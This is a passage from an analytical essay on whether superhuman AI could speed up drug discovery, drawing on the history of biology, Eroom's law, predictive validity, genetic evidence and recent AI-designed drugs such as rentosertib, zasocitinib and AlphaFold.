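Computers may have helped with other drugs earlier in less visible ways, for example by analysing trial results, so 49 years is the lag for this route only. Much of that time had little to do with computing, because chemists had to learn to purify and crystallise the right proteins, and somebody had to discover which proteins were worth targeting. If computers had arrived three years later, dorzolamide might have been delayed by less than that, because the protein work may have been slower than the computing. The commenter's guess that medicine would be at least a few years behind may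 be too high, at least for drugs of this kind.

### Physicists who became biologists

Von Neumann remained a mathematician, but several physicists of his time moved into biology. They are a closer comparison for an AI working to improve drug discovery.

Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist, went to California in 1937 and learned from the biologist Emory Ellis how to work with viruses that infect bacteria. In 1943 he and Salvador Luria used such viruses to find out how bacteria become resistant to them. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to a virus and counted the survivors. If the virus caused the resistance, the counts would be similar. If resistance came from chance mutations before the virus arrived, a few cultures would have very large counts, because an early mutant would have had time to multiply. A few cultures did have very large counts. The experiment needed little more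 than dishes, bacteria and good mathematical reasoning, and researchers still use it to estimate mutation rates.

Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, took a course on these viruses in 1947. By 1950 he and Aaron Novick had developed the chemostat, a vessel that keeps bacteria growing at a steady rate. Jacques Monod, in Paris, described a similar device the same year. Szilard reportedly complained that as a physicist he could lie in the bath and think for hours, but as a biologist he had to keep getting out to look up facts.

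Crick had a degree in physics and had designed naval mines during the war. He turned to biology in 1947 and six years later published the structure of DNA with Watson, a trained biologist. They relied on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin and others. Walter Gilbert was teaching theoretical physics at Harvard when he started laboratory work on RNA in 1960. In 1977 he and Allan Maxam published a method for reading DNA sequences. Frederick Sanger, a biochemist, published another that year, and his became the standard.

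These careers support the idea that clever outsiders can bring new methods to biology, as Delbrück, Szilard and Gilbert did. But it took them between three and 17 years, and all of them had to learn laboratory work or find partners who knew it. The near-ties with Monod and Sanger, like the history of CRISPR, suggest that other people would soon have found something similar. These are also four of the most successful physicists to move into biology, so a typical one probably achieved much less.

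George Gamow tried to contribute without becoming a biologist. Less than a year after Watson and Crick's discovery, he proposed a code by which DNA could specify proteins. The exhibition text *DNA* treats his proposal as a real contribution despite its errors, and the proposal did get others thinking about the problem. Several very able theorists, including Crick, then proposed elegant codes that were also wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, two little-known biochemists, identified the first "word" of the real code by adding artificial RNA to the contents of broken-up bacteria and seeing which protein chain formed. Greater intelligence might have led someone to that experiment sooner, but more theorising about codes probably wouldn't have produced the answer.

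### One man and many copies

An AI as clever as von Neumann would have several advantages over him. One is that it could know every field. An AI that had read both the 1948 lecture and the genetics of the time might have noticed the connection Pauling missed. It would have understood sooner what kind of molecule to look for, but it couldn't have told Lederberg which parts of the cell did what.

A superhuman intelligence could also choose to work on medicine, which von Neumann never did. This would help, though perhaps less than it seems, because the tools that mattered most came from outside medicine. Someone who wanted better drugs in 1945 would probably not have started by building electronic computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and the Monte Carlo method came from weapons research.

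A very large number of copies could get around this by working on many tools at once, including ones with no obvious medical use. They could also join every research group and pass ideas between them. But copies of one system probably share its blind spots, so a million of them may be much less useful than a million different scientists. Crick and Watson, for example, helped each other partly because they knew different things.

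An AI thinking at 100 times human speed would do six months of thinking in less than two days, so it might have finished the EDVAC draft over a weekend. The engineers would still have needed years to make the memory reliable, unless the AI also found a kind of memory that was easier to build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine these advantages by imagining a civilisation of copies of von Neumann, Marie Curie, Steve Jobs and other exceptional people, all running at 10,000 times our speed. They argue that this civilisation would notice that waiting for experiments was its main bottleneck and would find ways to shorten the wait. The argument appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

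We can't judge from von Neumann's career whether they are right. It does show that great ability can help medicine through tools, even tools built for other purposes, which answers the claim that he is irrelevant because he discovered no drug. But it doesn't show that every great mind will produce such a tool, or how soon the drugs would follow. An AI that worked on the computer, the protein crystals and the chemistry together might have needed far less than 49 years to get to dorzolamide. Von Neumann worked only on the computer, so we can't estimate from his example how much time such an AI would have saved.

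## How much a better method of choosing drugs is worth

Computers were one of many tools that improved while researchers were learning to design drugs like dorzolamide. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, list several others. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Reading DNA has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. By 2016, calculating the structure of a protein from X-rays, as Kendrew did, took at most a thousandth of the working hours it had taken 50 years earlier. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a target has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

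The research cost of each new drug, adjusted for inflation, doubled about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold rise, even though drugs should have become cheaper to find. Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and three colleagues named this "Eroom's law" in 2012. The name reverses the spelling of Moore in Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. The cost per drug rose because the industry spent more and more, not because companies brought out fewer drugs. The FDA approved 20 to 30 in a typical year.

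This is a problem for premise 4, that new methods would yield more drugs, because the number of drugs per dollar fell even as many new methods arrived. The premise can still hold if those methods improved the wrong thing.

### Explanations for Eroom's law

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes in 2012, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises:

- Old drugs stay good. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. Companies have much the same problem when a cheap older drug already treats a disease well.
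- Regulators have become more cautious. Each drug scandal tends to bring new requirements, and officials rarely remove old ones.
- Companies spent too freely. While profits were high, they added staff and projects without much evidence that these would lead to more drugs.
- Researchers expected too much from molecular biology and mass screening. They assumed that a molecule that acts strongly on one protein in a dish would probably help a patient.

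Competition from old drugs, stricter rules and loose spending would have raised costs however good the laboratory methods were. Drug research might have become even more expensive without the new methods, so Eroom's law doesn't prove that they were useless. Researchers' excessive faith in screening matters most for the argument about AI, because it suggests that they had powerful methods of the wrong kind.

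The trend changed around 2010. Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, describes a modest recovery in which annual approvals roughly doubled but each new drug suited fewer patients. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the 46 were designated for rare diseases, those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

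Costs have kept rising, but more slowly than before. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. At the old pace, costs would have more than tripled over those 15 years, even before inflation. Deloitte's figures cover large companies, so they aren't comparable with Sertkaya and colleagues' average.

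Deloitte also estimates that these companies can expect a return of 7.0% a year on their research, but only 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) attributes the recent improvement to higher sales forecasts. The average forecast for a drug's sales in its best year rose from $510 million to $598 million in a single year. The improvement therefore doesn't show that drugs have become easier to find.

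Drug companies already have plenty of candidates. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, Citeline counted 5,995 drugs in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025. The count fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because Citeline changed how it collects data. That is still almost four times the 2001 count, but approvals have grown much less.

### Better tests and more candidates

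Scannell and Bosley think the industry became very good at testing large numbers of candidates but neglected how well the tests predict results in patients. A simple calculation shows why the accuracy of those predictions could matter a lot.

Suppose each drug candidate has a true value, meaning how well it would work in patients, and a score in a preclinical model. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average. If the correlation between them is *r*, a candidate with score *s* has an expected true value of *r* × *s*. With a correlation of 0.5, a molecule that scores 3 in rats has an expected true value of only 1.5. The rest of its high score came from luck or something peculiar to rats.

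Suppose researchers test *N* candidates and pick the one with the highest score. Its expected true value is *r* times the highest score expected among *N* random draws. That expected highest score is about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. It grows slowly because extreme scores are rare. The table gives the expected true value of the chosen candidate.

| Correlation with results in patients | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
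|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 3.95 |

At a correlation of 0.5, increasing the number of candidates tested from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the expected value from 1.62 to 1.93. Raising the correlation to 0.6 while still testing 1,000 candidates does slightly better, at 1.94. A correlation of 0.7 with 1,000 candidates gives a higher expected value than a correlation of 0.5 with 100,000.

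A difference of 0.3 matters when only exceptional candidates succeed. Suppose a drug must be in the top 1% by true value to reach the market. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, the chosen candidate has about a 21% chance of being in that top 1%. Either improvement raises the chance to about 32%.

In their own, more elaborate calculation, Scannell and Bosley set a pass mark and worked out what share of the candidates that pass would succeed. They did this for one case where 1 candidate in 100 is good enough and another where only 1 in 100,000 is. Over much of the range they examined, adding 0.1 to the correlation helped more than testing ten times as many candidates.

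They also looked at using several tests in a row, such as tests in cells and then in animals. In an example where a tenth of all candidates are good enough and each test has a pass mark that a tenth would meet, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. With two tests at 0.7, finding one takes 33 candidates, and with three at 0.6 it takes 70. The single test also lets through a smaller share of bad candidates. Adding a test can even make the final choice worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and has little to do with results in patients. Agreement between a cell test and a rat test is therefore weak evidence that either predicts what will happen in people.

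### What the calculation leaves out

The simple version assumes that the correlation is the same for extreme scores as for ordinary ones, that the candidates are independent, and that testing more of them doesn't make each test less accurate. Real collections contain many near-copies of the same molecule, so 10,000 compounds may amount to far fewer independent tries, and testing more of them would help even less. But if a few candidates are far better than a normal distribution predicts, a larger search would gain more. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and usually got similar results. They add that the numbers would be different in late clinical trials, where many of the remaining drugs work.

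The calculation also leaves out cost. A company knows the price of robots that test ten times as many compounds, but it can't simply buy a rise in correlation from 0.5 to 0.6. It may not even notice such a rise, because measuring predictive validity properly would require giving patients many candidates, including those that did badly in the preclinical model. Scannell and Bosley expect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as experimental noise. They suggest testing preclinical models on standard sets of drugs whose effects in people are already known, at least for diseases that have some approved drugs.

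A new method is therefore worth a lot if it better predicts how patients will respond to a drug, and much less if it only supplies more candidates. A program that proposes 100,000 molecules where chemists would have proposed 1,000 adds only about 0.1 to the expected value when the correlation is 0.1, but about 1.0 when it is 0.9. So Amodei's millions of AI copies would be most useful to researchers who already had a good test. If the copies could invent a good test, the existing chemistry and screening machines would also become more productive.

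Like a better way of choosing targets, such a test would mainly increase the number of drugs per year. Researchers would also have to come to trust it before relying on it.

### Why good preclinical models go out of use

Scannell and Bosley suspect that Eroom's law is largely the result of past success in finding drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure respond to drugs much as people do, so researchers used them to find very good drugs. When the patents on those drugs expired, other companies could sell copies, often at about a tenth of the original price. Scannell reports that such generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and over 90% now. Companies had little reason to keep looking for treatments for these diseases, so they stopped using the animal models that had worked best.

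Drug developers moved on to diseases that have poor preclinical models, such as advanced Alzheimer's and cancers that have spread. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it doesn't lead to the cure that would make it unnecessary. The average validity of the models in use could therefore fall even while every laboratory technique improves. In the simple calculation, a fall in the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.34 is enough to cancel the gain from going from 1,000 candidates to 800,000.

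The recovery since 2010 fits this account. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, and modern genetics lets researchers identify patients who have it and build a preclinical model with the same fault. Common diseases usually have many causes, so genetics has helped much less with them.

Scannell and Bosley object that the common claim that the easy drugs have already been found is circular if the only evidence for it is the cost of finding new ones. Their own explanation, that preclinical models have become less valid on average, at least says what made the old drugs easy to find. But it is a hypothesis, as they say themselves, because nobody measured the models' average validity in 1960 and compared it with today's. The failure rates that Filipova and colleagues collected were about as high in the 1960s as in the 2010s, which doesn't obviously fit a long decline in validity,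 though Scannell and Bosley cite other studies in which failure became more common after the 1970s.

Companies also have a weak financial incentive to develop better disease models. A company can patent a new molecule, but it can't easily keep the benefits of a new model to itself. Once an early trial shows that a drug mechanism works, competitors can use the mechanism without paying for the model that revealed it. Scannell concludes that companies invest too much in chemistry and too little in the tools for judging it. He cites cancer, where around 1,500 compounds were in human trials by 2018, although nearly everyone involved believed the preclinical models were inadequate.

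A superhuman intelligence could make this problem smaller by making good models much cheaper to invent, though perhaps not to test.

### Genetic evidence as a better predictor

Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a particular protein weaker or stronger. Their health shows roughly what would happen if someone took a drug that acts on that protein for life. For example, people whose PCSK9 gene works poorly have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein also lower cholesterol. Because this evidence comes from people, it doesn't depend on rats responding the way people do.

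In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested how well genetic evidence predicts which drugs succeed. They compared 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, taken from development programmes added to a commercial database since 2000, with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one.

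Target-disease pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market. If 9% of pairs without support succeeded, about 23% of pairs with it would. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, probably in part because researchers can be more certain which gene is responsible. The advantage was generally smallest in Phase I and largest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, as we would expect if genetics helps researchers choose targets that matter in the disease.

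King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, re-examined a 2015 estimate that genetic support doubles the chance of approval and broadly confirmed it. The kind of genetic evidence also seems to matter. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* (2024) reports a ratio of 2.84 for approval when the target's gene has variants that probably damage the protein, but only 1.57 when a variant linked to the disease also affects a molecular measurement, such as how active a gene is.

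All of these studies look back at programmes whose results are already known. Minikel and colleagues found that most of the genetic support came to light only after the programme had begun. This is partly reassuring, because companies couldn't have favoured those drugs on the basis of that evidence. But a company that starts from a list of genes has a harder task. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the earlier studies leave it unclear how much companies would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets in advance, though newer genetic methods might increase the gain.

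Type 2 diabetes shows how few of the genes statistically linked to a disease can be targets of marketed drugs. Minikel and colleagues counted 19 genes behind inherited, single-gene forms of diabetes or related syndromes, and marketed diabetes drugs act on four of them. Population studies before 2020 had linked 217 genes to the disease. Leaving aside those that also had single-gene evidence, only one was the target of a marketed drug. Later studies added 645 genes, including two more such targets.

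Even a large gain in the success rate has a limited effect on costs. King and colleagues cite a prediction that raising the share of candidates with genetic support from 15% to 50% would reduce the direct research cost per new drug by about 22%, assuming that genetic support doubles the success rate. If every programme had genetic support and Minikel and colleagues' ratio of 2.6 still held, the same number of programmes would produce a little over twice as many drugs. This would greatly benefit patients, but it would offset only a small part of the hundredfold rise in costs.

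Genetic evidence gives mixed support to premise 2, that a lack of insight is the main obstacle. Companies have left most of this evidence unused. Only about 1.1% of the gene–disease pairs with genetic support have reached clinical trials, and 4.8% of the target–disease pairs now in trials have such support. Many of the proteins are hard to affect with a drug, and much of the evidence is recent, but an AI could probably find promising pairs that people have overlooked. However, the evidence exists only because researchers collected and read the DNA of many people. One database that Minikel and colleagues used covers 394,841 volunteers.

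It also takes a long time to turn a genetic finding into a medicine. For programmes that began with genetic evidence, Minikel and colleagues cite averages of 13 years from the discovery of the genetic link to the first trial and 21 years to approval.

### Whether more intelligence has already been tried

Eroom's law also suggests a more general objection. The industry's cost per drug has risen despite decades of extra scientists and better tools, so it isn't obvious why adding superhuman scientists would lower it. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo describes years of trying to understand why the search for new treatments has become less productive despite huge advances in basic science. In her reply to Amodei, she argues that the most significant barriers are "rarely a lack of intelligence".

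A defender of the argument can reply that the extra effort went mostly into having chemists make more molecules and robots test them faster. The calculation above shows how little that achieves when the tests are poor. On this view, people improved the wrong step, and an AI that understood the problem would work on the tests' predictive validity instead.

I think this reply is only partly right, because researchers also tried to improve validity. They bred mice with altered genes to imitate human diseases, studied how diseases work, and looked for early signs in the body that a treatment was helping. These efforts didn't stop costs from rising before 2010. Still, hiring more scientists of ordinary ability is a poor test of what much greater ability would do, and companies had little financial reason to assign their best people to disease models.

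Scannell expects AI to help drug discovery only modestly in the near term. Programs that find patterns need plenty of reliable data that resemble the problem at hand, and diseases with poor preclinical models lack such data. This is a weaker objection to Amodei's virtual biologist, which could try to get better data.

Teslo prefers to get better data by learning more from patients. Her main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient's blood, alter them to recognise a cancer, and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells very well in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. Researchers couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the cells were missing their target, receiving too weak a signal, or failing for some other reason.

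They found out by taking many measurements in small trials, usually with fewer than ten patients. They counted the altered cells in the blood and learned that the cells arrived safely and then quickly disappeared. Other tests showed that the cells could recognise the cancer but became less active over time. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal to keep working, and the early designs supplied only one. Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a second signal, and in a study published in 2011 the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months.

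The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017 for children and young adults with a severe form of leukaemia. In the trial that led to approval, 82% of treated patients went into complete remission. About 55 to 60% were alive after five years, compared with 10 to 20% of such patients before the therapy.

The relevant biology was already known, so a superhuman immunologist might have included the second signal from the start, which could have saved years. But even June's group hadn't expected such a small dose of cells to work so well. The first design had looked excellent in laboratory tests, so a designer who relied on them would have had little reason to change it.

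## What AI systems have found in biology so far

Patients have now taken drugs that AI programs helped design, so we can check the argument against results. The results so far are new molecules, new findings about how the body works, and new methods. Only the new methods directly test the commenter's claim, which was about methods. But the molecules have by far the longest record, and they show how much good design can achieve when drugs are still tested the same way.

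### New molecules

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. One program analysed data on gene activity and picked out TNIK, a protein that passes on signals that promote scarring. Another proposed molecules that would fit into a pocket in the protein. Getting from the target to a molecule ready for formal preclinical tests took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug tolerable.

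*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the Phase IIa trial, in which 71 Chinese patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks alongside their usual medicines. Doctors measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the average rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

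These results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. It split 71 patients into four equal groups, so each average comes from about 18 people. The 98.4 figure is for only one of the three doses, although the benefit tended to rise with the dose. The investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients, according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*.

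Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes the next trial, in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient took a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase III and the review would therefore take at least twice as long as finding the target and designing the molecule.

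Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Takeda tested it in two Phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on a trial of about 600 patients that compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same target. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib reached the highest score for skin clearance, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Takeda paid for at least part of this research, but the trials were randomised and the differences between the groups were large. The FDA is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027, according to Takeda.

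It is less clear how much AI contributed to this success. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the molecule, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with a combination of physics simulations and machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, would not call zasocitinib the first AI-approved drug, since the compound dates from 2020. Zasocitinib is an example of improving an existing approach, because it is a better molecule for a protein, TYK2, that other chemists had already targeted.

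### Why no approvals is weak evidence

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reported in August that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, though investors and companies had put over $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024.

This is much weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because today's approvals mostly reflect the tools of a decade ago. IQVIA puts the median time in human trials and review at ten years, so a typical drug approved in 2026 entered its first trial around 2016, and the search for it began earlier. Even zasocitinib, whose effects appear on the skin within weeks, will have taken six or seven years from when the compound was identified to the FDA's decision.

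The same delay can also lead people to give AI too much credit. When Moderna's cancer vaccine was in the news in August 2026, some people in Silicon Valley cited it as proof that AI now discovers vaccines. Moderna did use machine learning, as most large biomedical projects do, but Transformer points out that the Phase I trials began in September 2022, after years of preclinical work and months before ChatGPT was released.

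Drugs from newer systems are only starting to arrive. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*. Most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, expects a sharp rise within three years. But he doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and he doubts they will be approved faster.

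### Success rates by phase

Hardly any of these drugs have finished the whole process, so the best available measure is how many get through each phase. The best-known figures come from a Boston Consulting Group analysis of AI-discovered molecules. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase I and 21 of them had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. In Phase II the success rate fell to about 40%, which ProMarket describes as ordinary for the industry.

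BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports estimates by the research firm PitchBook of trial success rates for companies built around AI. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a slightly higher rate for Phase II.

| Phase | AI-derived drugs | Comparison rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% | *Redefining drug discovery* |
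| Phase II | about 40% | about 40% | ProMarket |
| Phase II | 40% | 29% | BioSpace |
| Phase II | 45% | 29% | PYMNTS |

The Phase I result is unlikely to be luck. If each drug had a 65% chance of success, the top of the historical range, 21 or more out of 24 would succeed only about once in 75 tries. But AI may not be the cause. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood diseases and types of molecule, which are less likely to cause safety problems. A fairer comparison would match each AI-derived drug with one developed without AI for an equally familiar target.

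Whether AI-derived drugs do better than others in Phase II depends largely on which industry average they are compared with. Their 40% success rate is higher than the 29% that PitchBook uses for the industry, but close to Sertkaya and colleagues' average of 36%. The sample is also tiny, as AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials, according to BioSpace. If all ten were Phase II trials, four succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The newer figure of 45% also comes from limited data.

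AI that designs better molecules for ordinary targets would produce roughly the pattern in the table. More drugs would pass Phase I, which mainly tests safety, but few more would pass Phase II, where the choice of target starts to matter.

Some failures also fit this explanation. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped work on a drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect. A better molecule would hardly have helped if the approach was weak. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its candidate REC-994.

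A gain in Phase I alone would still be useful. If 88% of AI-derived drugs got through Phase I, 40% of those got through Phase II, and the rest succeeded in later steps at the rates Sertkaya and colleagues found for ordinary drugs, about 20 in every 100 would reach the market, compared with 12 or 13 now. BCG concluded that the overall effect was positive but modest.

### Faster design

AI has probably already shortened the search for a molecule. Insilico selected 20 candidates for preclinical development between 2021 and 2024 and took an average of 12 to 18 months for each, according to *The Case for a Fully Autonomous Drug Discovery Pipeline* (2026). The usual time is three to six years. Insilico also made and tested only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

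Large companies report similar gains, according to CNA. Novartis used to take three years to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, and now takes 18 months to two years. Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, each lasting eight weeks. It now needs about three rounds of four weeks each. If both changes apply to the same projects, this work has fallen from about 64 weeks to about 12.

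These figures come from the companies themselves, which have reason to choose their best examples. But several competitors report savings of roughly the same size, and computers should speed up this kind of work. The savings come before the first human trial, so they cut perhaps one to four years from the roughly 14 it takes to develop a drug. They also make candidates cheaper to produce, but producing candidates was already the part of drug research that had improved most.

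### New findings

The protein TNIK's link to fibrosis may be the best example of AI finding something biologists had missed. Zuojun Xu, lead investigator of the Phase III trial, says in Insilico's announcement that nobody had previously linked the protein to fibrosis. But *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes TNIK as a well-characterised target. Both can be true if biologists knew the protein well but not its role in fibrosis.

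If rentosertib succeeds in Phase III, the AI program will have picked a useful target from thousands of possibilities. Companies need this kind of help to move beyond the small group of proteins they keep returning to. Success would also support the idea that better analysis can find valuable things in existing data. But one success wouldn't show how often such a program is right, because we would also need to know how many of its other suggestions failed.

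According to CNA, Novartis says AI tools helped it find five priority targets in kidney disease, and Bristol Myers Squibb says one of its drug candidates for sickle cell anaemia would not exist without its AI systems. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because the companies can't rerun the projects without AI to see what their scientists would have found.

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign credit even when the discovery is public. Reuters reported that Anthropic said its AI model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and some of them, like the cutting protein in CRISPR, become laboratory tools. But a research group in Copenhagen said that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really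 make a scientific discovery on its own?*

How much Claude contributed depends on what the group had told it. Claude may have added little if the scientists had already worked out what the enzymes do, but it may have supplied the insight they lacked if they had only puzzling observations and no explanation. Settling this would require comparing what the scientists entered with what Claude returned, then giving another copy of Claude only the information that was public at the time.

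Even on the reading most favourable to Claude, this would be a finding rather than a method, as CRISPR was until 2012.

### New methods

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest case of AI changing how biologists work. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that determines what it can stick to. AlphaFold predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. Kendrew needed years to work out the shape of one protein, myoglobin. Even with modern equipment, a doctoral student can spend years preparing a handful of proteins for imaging under a microscope, Transformer reports.

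In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly all human proteins. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the typical error in the backbone's position was less than one angstrom, about the width of a small atom, in the predictions the program rated most reliable. The work earned a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024.

DeepMind had unusually good conditions for building AlphaFold. Structural biologists had spent decades measuring proteins and putting the results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind could train the program on these examples and knew exactly what a correct answer looked like. Biologists also had ways to check a prediction against a measured structure. Mojica's search in 2003 had likewise depended on a database that other people had spent decades filling.

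AlphaFold strongly supports premise 1, that better methods exist than those in use. It gives mixed support to premise 2, because it required both the accumulated data and a new idea about how to learn from them. But it is a poor test of premise 3, that a superhuman intelligence would have the necessary insights sooner, because people at DeepMind invented it. The commenter's argument depends on an AI scientist that invents new methods, whereas AlphaFold is an AI program that serves as one.

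Some proteins have no visible pocket for a drug to fit into, but one may open briefly as the protein moves. PocketMiner, a program trained on simulations of moving proteins, predicts where these pockets will appear. Given one place where a pocket opens and one where it doesn't, it ranks the first higher about 87% of the time. Its results suggest that more than half of the proteins without an obvious pocket may have a hidden one. If that is right, many more proteins could become drug targets, but chemists would still have to find out which ones matter in disease.

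Machine learning can also make accurate calculations affordable. Chemists can calculate from physics how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, but each calculation takes hours on an expensive processor. In one published example, researchers ran the full calculation on about 6% of 10,000 similar compounds and used the results to train a program that predicted which others were worth calculating. This found about three-quarters of the best hundred compounds and cut the cost from around $160,000 to under $10,000.

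These methods mostly give chemists information about a molecule and a protein, not about what happens when a patient takes the drug. In the previous section's calculation, they make it much easier to search through candidates but do little to raise the correlation with results in patients.

A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how a protein and a drug molecule fit together, and was much more accurate than older programs on a standard set of tests. But the molecules in its predictions can have distorted bonds or the wrong mirror-image form, and programs of this kind may do worse on proteins unlike those they were trained on. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore recommends treating the predictions as hypotheses to test experimentally.

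It is too early to say how many medicines AlphaFold will lead to. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised at least $7.7 billion without starting a human trial or announcing which drugs it is working on, as BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reported in November 2026. But DeepMind released the human protein structures only about five years ago, and dorzolamide came 36 years after the structure of myoglobin.

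### When the AI suggests the improvement

In December 2025, OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had improved a procedure for cloning, which biologists use to copy pieces of DNA. This is closer to what the commenter had in mind because the model worked on a method instead of a molecule.

It is still a small example. Cloning was already routine, so a better procedure saves laboratories some time and material but doesn't let them learn anything they couldn't learn before. The task also suited a language model, because a lot has been written about cloning and researchers can tell within days whether a change has worked. The two companies reported their own result, so it would be more convincing if other laboratories repeated it and specialists judged how new the idea was.

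Sanofi says that using AI to help interpret early biological results let it skip a dose-finding study for lunsekimig, an asthma drug still in development, and saved at least a year. This example may matter more for the argument because it shortened clinical development itself, while most of the other savings come before the first human trial. Other companies will have a reason to try the same thing if the dose turns out to be well chosen, but a poor choice may show why the study was needed.

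In *The Case for a Fully Autonomous Drug Discovery Pipeline*, researchers at Insilico and Eli Lilly propose a system in which a scientist would ask for a drug for a particular disease, and a central AI would choose the target, design the molecule, direct laboratory robots and plan the trials. They claim that the basic components already work separately, but warn that an AI system can produce plausible but false results, and that an early mistake can pass from one component to the next. They want people to oversee the important decisions.

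In none of these cases did an AI conceive a new method on the scale of CRISPR or DNA sequencing that now helps to produce approved drugs. The approval delay alone would be enough to explain the lack of drugs, but not the lack of major AI-invented methods, since laboratories took up CRISPR within months of the first demonstrations.

### Fields with faster answers

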